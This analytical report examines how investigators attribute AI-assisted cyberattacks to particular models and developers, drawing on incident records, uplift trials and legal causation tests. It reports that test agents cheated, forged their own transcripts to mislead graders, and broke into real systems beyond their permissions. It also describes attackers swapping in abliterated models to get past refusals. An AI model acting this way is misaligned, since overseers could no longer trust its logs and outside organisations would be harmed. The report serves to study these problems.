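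To check that the records were complete, the researchers took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity during the attack, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

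The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already cheated to get what they needed to produce the right answer, but they wrongly expected OpenAI's automatic grader to check for cheating and reject it.

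The same mistaken belief led agents to look for ways to falsify their own transcripts, so that the grader would think they had solved the task properly. This made the evidence less reliable. Some agents made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

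OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues describe, unless OpenAI was referring to different logs. The agents might also have changed the message board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained extensive control over the systems that ran it. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had significantly altered the copy.

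The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Anyone contesting the findings could reasonably object to the reliance on Sol.

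OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates, supplied the data, had to agree to the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, which substantially changed the report. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

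Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is enough to call the involvement of both models "established". Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's, outside researchers examined many of the transcripts, and OpenAI accepted a conclusion that damaged it. Any account of exactly how the models divided the work is better described as "probable", since it relies on transcripts with gaps and some false entries.

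### Other intrusions found in developers' records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

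McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that the earliest of the three intrusions was in April and that Anthropic found them by reading its own transcripts. Nobody had traced an attack to Claude from the victims' side. The first victim therefore had no public explanation from Anthropic for about three months. If it hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, it couldn't have looked for further damage or preserved its logs during that time, and some of those logs might have been gone by the time Anthropic published its explanation.

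The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one intrusion. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the AI-assisted search overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they revealed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. If a victim had asked on July 31 whether Claude was behind that attack, Anthropic might honestly have answered that it had checked and found nothing. A developer's failure to find a match therefore doesn't rule out its model, because the search may have been incomplete.

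Sometimes the tester has the key records instead of the developer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test the institute was running. An investigator who contacted only the model's developer might miss such a case.

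### If OpenAI had kept no logs, or stayed silent

If OpenAI had kept no records of its tests, Hugging Face would still have had the address of the Artifactory server and the Organization 1 account. Police could have asked Organization 1 who had connected to the account, and asked OpenAI why its server was involved. That might have been enough to make OpenAI a "probable" source. But OpenAI could have replied that outsiders had hijacked its server, and an inspection would have found signs of a break-in because OpenAI's own agents had broken into the server.

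The model would have been much harder to identify. Hugging Face had many of the agents' commands, but no outsider could have compared them with the research model's output. Investigators would have had no reliable way to separate the research model's work from Sol's, and might never have learned that the research model existed.

If OpenAI had kept the records but said nothing, investigators might eventually have traced the server's address and demanded OpenAI's logs, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They would have had to do so before the records disappeared. Evidence can be lost even in an honest repair, as when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July and cleared the agents' first message board, although it had preserved the old server's storage.

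Axios reports that after OpenAI admitted its role, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. California sued the company in November. Without the admission, officials would have had much less reason to pursue OpenAI rather than any other developer.

If OpenAI had not shared what it knew, the public would have had only Hugging Face's first account, which suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Schneier predicts an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. People could have suspected a Chinese model, since Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models. Without usage records, the developer they blamed would have struggled to prove its innocence. OpenAI's logs could have cleared it, but only if OpenAI had released them.

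The Hugging Face case was unusually favourable for investigators because the company that developed the models was also running them, had transcripts of what they did, and came forward within two days of its own alert. None of this is true of the payroll intruder's downloaded model.

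## What attackers leave behind when they use several models

OpenAI could name the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion because it was running them. When an outsider runs the models, investigators may have to wait for the attacker to make a mistake. In 2026, several attackers left their servers or log files open to anyone on the internet. Such files can show which tools an attacker used at each stage, which victims can rarely see. They are weaker evidence of which model powered a tool, who used the tool and how much harm it did.

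### Prompt logs

AI coding tools often keep a prompt log, a record of what the user asked, on the user's own computer. In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of logs from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

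Most of these are names of harnesses. Cursor, for example, is a code editor that offers models from several companies, so investigators can identify the model's developer from a Cursor log only if it records which model answered.

Finding an AI tool on an attacker's server doesn't prove that the tool contributed to the attack. One Turkish-speaking hacker took over file-sharing programs with weak passwords and used the computers running them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. The hacker used AI throughout the same server environment, but the conversations Talos recovered were about other work, such as repairing a login system. On this evidence, it is only "possible" that AI helped to build the mining tools.

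Talos had a French-speaking hacker's tools, the files the hacker had collected from 54 targets, and standing instructions that told an AI assistant how to work on the tools. Given those instructions, AI probably helped build the tools. But Talos did not have the hacker's conversations with the assistant, so it is hard to tell which parts the AI wrote and which the hacker wrote or copied.

Even a full conversation log may not show whether any harm followed. Another operator had an AI write a series of marketing emails that exploited a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Investigators can confirm from the logs that the AI wrote the emails, but not that anyone sent them. To connect a prompt log to a harm, they usually need a matching record from the victim.

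In one of the cases, a Spanish-speaking hacker set up an agent called Alex, using the OpenClaw harness, to look for weaknesses in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, so the hacker switched to an uncensored one. The agent then copied at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. Alex's identity and instructions were in separate files, so the hacker could replace the model and keep the agent. A victim who recognised Alex in two attacks therefore could not have been sure that both used the same model.

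### BOSSAI

The most detailed record so far comes from BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents that one person in Taiwan aimed at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. *BOSSAI*, a report by the security company Acronis dated November 4, 2026, is based on the operator's own server. The server first looked like a badly configured development system, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools and victims' data.

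*Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that nine of the agents were active during the period Acronis examined. Some looked after servers, while others scanned for weaknesses, wrote reports or attacked. They couldn't communicate with each other, so the operator often copied and pasted reports from one agent to another.

Commercial models built much of the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Several asked the operator for proof that the work was legal. Chinese commercial open-weight models also refused. The operator therefore used locally run "abliterated" models, which had been modified to remove refusals, for almost all the attacking agents.

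The local models were less capable. They reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, treated failed tests as successes and missed real targets. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* found a similar weakness in 82 simulated attacks on cloud systems. The original Qwen3.8-27B model gained administrator access in eight of its runs (20.5%), but abliterated versions did so in only one (2.3%). With so few successes, the size of the gap is uncertain.

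False findings make the agents' own records a poor measure of harm. One of BOSSAI's scanning tools reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, but the flaw did not exist. More than half of the serious findings from one testing tool were false. Of the hundreds of organisations on the operator's lists, the agents got into systems or collected data at about ten:

- In Taiwan, they copied emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, and account data from a lending company.
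- In Thailand, they extracted data from three universities. At one, this included an administrator table with 2,563 rows.
- In Mexico, the operator compiled about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses.

It is unclear whether the attackers stole patient data, one of the most serious claims. Acronis states in its summary that breaches at emergency services and universities led to the theft of medical and personal data. But as The Hacker News points out, in its detailed account of a Taipei ambulance platform, Acronis describes patient records only as exposed. The records, which included heart readings and video from ambulances, were available without a login. If they were exposed but not stolen, whoever set up the platform had already exposed them, and BOSSAI found them.

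The number of people involved is also uncertain. The researchers are highly confident that one person in Hualien City ran the agents. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that Taiwanese investigators identified three suspects, two of them now in detention, in a case involving ambulance data allegedly sold to funeral homes. If this is the same operation, both accounts could be right, since one person may have run the agents while others sold the data.

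The finding that local models did most of the attacking is "probable". The evidence is detailed, but it is one company's reading of one server. Knowing a local model's type isn't enough to identify the particular model. Alger (2026) reports that researchers found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days.

### Models from several developers

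Other attackers have combined models from different companies. Cyber Security News (2026) describes an operation from June 2026 that was partly aimed at Taiwan. The operator's logs show Claude Code running commands and keeping sessions open, while DeepSeek-v4-pro planned attacks, wrote scripts and adapted exploits. These logs support a division of work by stage, as the BOSSAI files do:

| Operation | Stage | Who or what did it |
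|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Building servers and writing code | Mostly commercial models |
| BOSSAI | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Almost entirely local models with refusals removed |
| BOSSAI | Passing results between agents | The operator, by hand |
| June 2026 operation | Running commands and keeping sessions open | Claude Code |
| June 2026 operation | Planning attacks, writing scripts and adapting exploits | DeepSeek-v4-pro |

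The last two rows compare a harness, Claude Code, with a model, DeepSeek. Users can configure Claude Code to send requests to another company's model, so traces of Claude Code make Claude's involvement likely but don't prove it. Investigators could settle the question from Anthropic's records if they knew which account to look for. The name DeepSeek doesn't show where the model ran. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the operator could have used the company's own service, another host or a private copy.

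Other operators show the same pattern. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a campaign that used commercial models as components in attacks on targets in Taiwan, Indonesia, Vietnam and mainland China. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that the group CyberCartel used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

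Public accounts don't always name every model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers a group the security company links to China. Its summary names DeepSeek but calls the other model only "another commercial LLM". Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) names only one model, DeepSeek, in its headline. A reader could easily conclude that the group used only one developer's model in its campaign against more than 200 organisations, when it used two models.

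Investigators also cannot infer an elaborate harness from a successful attack. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises an October report in which CrowdStrike examined four groups using AI agents. Two had sophisticated harnesses, while the other two had simple ones and still broke into many organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that engineering complexity is not the main barrier to larger campaigns.

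Some attackers use only open-weight models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes research by the Israeli company Dream into an attack by suspected Chinese hackers. The attackers used eight open models and compromised 85 government accounts, according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. If they ran the models on their own machines, no provider would have records that could confirm which models they used.

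### Resold and stolen access

A provider's records identify the account that sent a request, but that account may not belong to the person who wrote the request. ThreatDown (2026), a security company's report on cybercrime, found that most products sold as criminal AI are mainstream models behind a new interface, resold access to a legitimate service, or frauds that deliver nothing. Models that criminals have trained from scratch are extremely rare. A criminal product's name is therefore poor evidence of which model it uses.

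A reseller usually runs a proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the provider and returns the answers. Talos describes NewAPI, open-source software that does this for several providers and tracks each customer's usage and bills. The provider sees the proxy's account and internet address, and only the proxy's operator can match a request to a customer.

Suppose the payroll intruder had bought access to the chatbot from a reseller who served 500 customers through one account. The provider could still identify the model by finding the email to the accountant in its logs. But the account would lead to the reseller, who might have kept no customer records or taken payment in a hard-to-trace form.

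A proxy can also make the attacker's records wrong. A dishonest reseller could advertise an expensive model and send the requests to a cheaper one. The attacker's prompt log would list a model that never received the requests, and investigators who relied on it would blame the wrong developer. They could discover the switch by checking the log against the records of the listed model's provider, if those records were complete.

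When attackers use stolen access, the account belongs to another victim. Axios reports that some of the attackers in Talos's logs appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts and access keys. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign of such theft, known as LLMjacking, that generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The provider's log could still establish which model answered, but anyone who treated the account holder as the attacker would be blaming a victim.

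### Malware that names its model

Some malicious programs query an AI model while they run, so their code has to specify where to send the queries and usually which model to use. LAMEHUG, for example, queried Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's service, according to VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. The program used the model to survey infected computers and collect documents.

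The model name in a program's requests is better evidence of which model it used than the name an agent gives when asked, because a service normally returns an error if it doesn't offer the requested model. The requested name is less reliable if the requests go through a proxy.

In the LAMEHUG case, the model's developer and its provider were also different companies. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, but LAMEHUG sent its requests to Hugging Face, so Alibaba's logs may contain no trace of them.

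Investigators can name the right model and still give a mistaken account of an attack. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then revealed that PromptLock was their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning site during testing.

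ESET had identified the model correctly. It had also said that the program looked like an unfinished prototype and that it had seen no attacks using it. The mistake was to treat an academic experiment as the work of criminals. The experiment had no victims, so there was no harm to attribute to OpenAI or anyone else. Investigators who find a malicious program that specifies a model know that someone built the program, but they need evidence from a victim to show that someone used it.

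### Careless attackers and security vendors

Most of the detailed evidence above exists because attackers failed to protect their own files. Skilled attackers can make this mistake too. Bot Mutiny reports that Vapor Panda, which broke deep into the networks of two foreign ministries in Latin America, directed its agents from a server that intermittently exposed their transcripts. Attackers who secure their servers and delete their logs will rarely appear in studies like these, and nobody knows how many such attackers there are.

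The sample may also misrepresent which models attackers prefer. Axios reports that the hackers in Talos's study mostly used closed models, but Talos was studying prompt logs, which it describes as something cloud-based models leave behind. Suppose 1,000 attackers use hosted models and another 1,000 use local ones. If 5% of the hosted group and 1% of the local group expose readable logs, researchers will find 50 hosted cases and 10 local ones. Hosted models will seem to account for 83% of attacks, when the true share is half.

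Published cases are also a small selection of the cases investigators know about. CrowdStrike was tracking 26 attackers that used AI agents over 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*), but its October report described four. The two numbers may cover different periods, so they don't give an exact share. AI developers select cases too. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A developer's report is also unlikely to cover attacks that used only other companies' models.

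Cisco, Acronis, CrowdStrike, Tracebit and ThreatDown all sell security products, so they benefit when AI attacks seem common and dangerous, though their findings could still be right. Acronis devoted much of its report to failures, which do little to make the threat look worse, so its account of the refusals and false findings is more credible.

Outsiders could check such claims more easily if vendors shared the original logs with the developers they name and with an independent investigator. A developer could then look for the same prompts in its own records. For BOSSAI, that could confirm what the commercial models built and what they refused to do, but not what the local models did.

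## Measuring how much one model contributed

BOSSAI's files show which kinds of model did which work, but not how the operation would have gone without them. Investigators have to estimate that, even when they know what each model did.

### Removing one model at a time

The counterfactual test compares the chance of harm with a model and without it, keeping everything else the same. Take a new invented attack, in which model A looks for weaknesses in a network and model B writes programs to exploit them. The attacker's chance of success is:

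- 10% with neither model
- 15% with A alone
- 20% with B alone
- 50% with both.

Together the models add 40 percentage points. Removing A from the pair subtracts 30 points (50 − 20), and removing B subtracts 35 (50 − 15). These sum to 65 points, rather than 40, because 25 points appear only when the attacker has both models, and the test counts those 25 once for each model.

In the payroll breach, the same test understated the two tools' combined contribution, and Sardianos and colleagues' measure of the gap was about 0.71. In this case, the measure is (40 − 65) / 40, or about −0.63. The negative value means that the models depend on each other.

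One way to make the shares add up is to introduce the models one at a time. If A comes first, it adds 5 points and B then adds 35. If B comes first, it adds 10 and A then adds 30. Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, average each model's addition over every possible order:

A: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points

B: (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

The two averages add up to exactly 40, which would be convenient for dividing a bill between two developers. But A's 17.5 points are the result of a sharing rule and don't correspond to anything that would actually happen. Removing A would lower the attacker's chance of success by 30 points.

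### When the attacker has a substitute

Now suppose that the attacker could have used another model, A′, which is exactly as good as A. Removing only A would not change the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker would switch to A′ and still have a 50% chance. Whichever model the attacker used, its developer could truthfully say that the model made no difference. Yet removing both models would cut the chance of success to 20%.

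Shapley values don't solve this problem. If A′ is added as a third contributor, A and A′ get about 6.7 points each and B gets 26.7. A's share falls by more than half, from 17.5 points, although its role in the attack is unchanged, and A′ gets the same share as A although the attacker never ran it. Leaving A′ out restores A's 17.5 points but ignores the fact that A′ could have replaced A.

Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation distinguish two versions of this problem. In overdetermination, two causes both operate, and either would have been enough. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup can. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines both using structural equations, which state how each event depends on others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known account of causation based on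 such equations.

To see how it works, ignore model B and treat success as certain with either A or A′. Let A be 1 if the attacker runs A, S be 1 if the attacker runs the substitute, and H be 1 if the harm occurs:

S = 1 − A

H = 1 if A = 1 or S = 1

In the actual attack, A = 1, S = 0 and H = 1. Changing A to 0 makes S equal 1, so the harm still occurs and A fails the but-for test. Halpern's modified definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, lets an investigator hold other facts at their actual values while changing A. The attacker never ran the substitute, so the investigator can hold S at 0. Changing A to 0 then prevents the harm, so A is an actual cause.

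Overdetermination is harder. If the attacker ran both models and each found a way in, removing one while holding the other at its actual value leaves the harm in place. Under the modified definition, only the pair is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition would count each model as a cause on its own. So would a related approach that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

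These definitions show why it is wrong to argue that a model did nothing because another was available. But they only classify a model as contributing or not, so a model that wrote the decisive program may be classified the same way as one that contributed a small but necessary file. Investigators need experiments to estimate the size of a contribution.

### How uplift trials work

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. It also recommends testing the AI alone, to see whether the person adds anything.

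*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers take the difference between the groups as evidence of the model's contribution to real-world risk. That inference depends heavily on what the control group could use and what the researchers counted as success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

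Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and nine successes were too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. But they found that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a benefit that final success rates don't capture.

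RAND ran a cyber trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of three attacks, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost no one completed the two harder attacks. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started.

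Those numbers went out of date within months. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, with simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. An investigator who used the 18-point figure to assess an attack from the summer of 2026 would probably badly underestimate the AI's contribution.

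The choice of outcome can matter as much as the date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study used many of the same models as Hong and colleagues' trial, but its tasks were written questions and computer work instead of laboratory work. Its assignment was also only partly random. Neither result directly estimates how much AI would help a real attacker.

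A ratio of scores can't replace a ratio of success rates. In an Anthropic trial listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring bioweapons as people without it, but their plans weren't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

### Isolating one model

Most of these trials measured the effect of having AI, not of using one particular model. Hong and colleagues' participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including several at once, and they gained access to new ones during the study. This design is realistic, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues criticize single-model trials for missing how attackers combine models. But an investigator can't use such a result to work out how much Claude contributed.

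*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a single model before its release. The Amazon-led researchers had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only an internet search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By the researchers' definition, the model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks. They then changed its training and filters, and it no longer exceeded their thresholds in a second test. The original result therefore doesn't apply to the safer version, even though both are in some sense the same model.

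Providers can also change a model during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One saw a model start refusing more requests after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial where possible and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration.

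Gupta and colleagues' control group had a search engine but no rival models, so their trial could show what the model added to a search engine but not what it added to the AI that attackers already had. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people using current AI with people using the next generation. Control groups without any AI are also becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the software developers it surveyed had held back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small.

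Using existing AI as the baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared to boiling a frog. Suppose five successive models each add 3 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, together raising it from 10% to 25%. Each developer can report that its model added only 3 points, although the chance has more than doubled.

A trial could estimate the numbers for models A and B by using four groups: neither model, A alone, B alone and both. But it would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every combination of five models would take 32 groups, and nobody is likely to run trials like these after each attack.

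Researchers also disagree about how strict the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. The lenient approach makes sense for deciding whether to add safeguards before release, but less sense for blaming a developer after a harm, because a false alarm would then mean accusing the developer wrongly.

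### From an average to one attack

Suppose a large, well-run trial finds that 10% of attackers succeed without a model and 25% succeed with it. Someone then uses the model and succeeds. How likely is it that this attacker needed the model?

Out of 1,000 attackers, 100 would succeed without the model and 250 with it. If the model never turns a success into a failure, those 100 are among the 250. The other 150, or 60% of the successful attackers, needed the model. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how likely it is that an exposure, such as radiation, caused a patient's illness. With RR for the risk ratio, here 25 / 10 = 2.5, the formula is

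probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%

The result exceeds 50% whenever the model more than doubles the chance of success. The formula gives values from zero to about 62% across the confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' trial, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI would have been decisive in a given success.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The trial's groups were comparable, which random assignment should ensure.
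- The model never prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.
- Only success matters, not when it happens.
- The attacker had the same chances as the people in the trial, including similar skills, tools and targets.

The second assumption is doubtful. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed Hong and colleagues' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Suppose bad advice ruins 40 of the 100 attacks that would have succeeded without the model. Then only 60 of the 250 successful attackers would have succeeded without the model, and the other 190, or 76%, needed it. If the other assumptions hold, 60% is therefore a minimum.

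Ignoring time also makes the estimate too low. If every attacker would have succeeded a month later without the model, a long enough trial would give a risk ratio of 1 and a probability of causation of zero. The model would still have brought every attack forward by a month, which could matter a great deal to a company that was about to fix the flaw.

The last assumption causes the most trouble in a single case. Suppose half of the 1,000 attackers are skilled and succeed 20% of the time with or without the model. The other half are novices, who never succeed without it and succeed 30% of the time with it. The averages are still 10% and 25%. Of the 250 successful attackers, 100 are skilled and didn't need the model, while 150 are novices who did. The 60% figure is correct for the group, but the true figure is zero for each skilled attacker and 100% for each novice.

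RAND's results for novices and technical participants suggest that real attackers may differ in this way, though less neatly.

The probability of causation also depends on what the attacker could have used instead. If an older model offered a 22% chance of success, the risk ratio is 25 / 22 and the probability of causation is 12%, compared with 60% if the alternative was no AI at all. Both figures are correct. The attacker probably needed AI, but probably didn't need this particular model. Developers will naturally prefer the comparison with the older model, since it gives the lower figure, while victims will prefer the comparison with no AI.

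### Evidence about the particular attacker

Records of what each person did can be more informative than a group average. Rodriguez and colleagues used transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what people in the AI group did at a planning step that required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as choosing the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 33 had used the right ones in their last attempt, and four of those had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded at the task. Many failures may therefore have come from bad advice rather than poor laboratory technique. Such records can also show whether an attacker followed a model's advice or succeeded despite it.

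In the example with skilled attackers and novices, the odds that a successful attacker is a novice start at 150 to 100. Suppose the prompt log shows that the attacker asked what an administrator account is, a question asked by 45% of successful novices but only 5% of successful skilled attackers. Successful novices are nine times as likely to ask it, so the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, and the probability that the attacker needed the model rises from 60% to about 93%. A log in which the attacker kept correcting the model's mistakes would lower that probability.

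In the payroll case, the intruder's earlier emails could serve the same purpose. If the accountant had ignored four emails that the intruder wrote unaided, then answered the chatbot's within an hour, it would be "probable" rather than just "possible" that the chatbot made a material difference. This still wouldn't be established, because the accountant might have answered a fifth unaided email on a busier day.

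## What courts require to tie a harm to a developer

To win a lawsuit against the chatbot's developer, the payroll company would have to prove that the chatbot wrote the email, that the email helped cause its loss, and usually that the developer was negligent (unreasonably careless) or the product was defective. The usual standard of proof in US civil cases is "more likely than not", which is close to the grade of "probable". Identity and causation are separate requirements, so certainty about one can't make up for a lack of evidence about the other.

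Juries normally consider each requirement separately. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the chatbot wrote the email and, if it did, a 70% chance that the email mattered. Both figures exceed 50%, so the company suing could win, although the chance that both claims are true is only 49%.

### Legal tests of causation

In a negligence case, the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, whereas uplift trials compare people with and without a model. If a more careful developer's chatbot would have refused to write the email, the court has to ask what the intruder would have done next. The intruder might have used the downloaded model to write an equally good email.

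California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened anyway. The main exception is when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, courts can hold whoever negligently started either fire liable. The same reasoning could apply to two models, but only if the attacker actually ran both.

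A careless developer is liable only for harm of a foreseeable kind, and a criminal's deliberate act can break the legal chain between the carelessness and the harm. It generally doesn't if the risk of that sort of crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable for a burglary. Criminals' use of chatbots to write fraudulent emails is well known, so the payroll chatbot's developer would struggle to argue that the fraud was unforeseeable. Its better defence would be that its safeguards were reasonable, or that stronger ones wouldn't have prevented the harm.

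In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison works best for hosted models, since the developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it on release.

### Chatbot conversations as evidence

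In lawsuits over chatbots, saved conversations usually show which product the person used. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam. The parents call his death the predictable result of design choices.

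OpenAI accepts that Adam used ChatGPT but denies that the chatbot caused his death. In a court filing quoted by Futurism, it attributes his death, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse" of the product. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and accused the parents of quoting the conversations selectively. OpenAI also said in its filing that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

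The words "in whole or in part" combine two defences. OpenAI owes nothing if misuse was the whole cause, and a California jury can reduce the damages if misuse was part of the cause.

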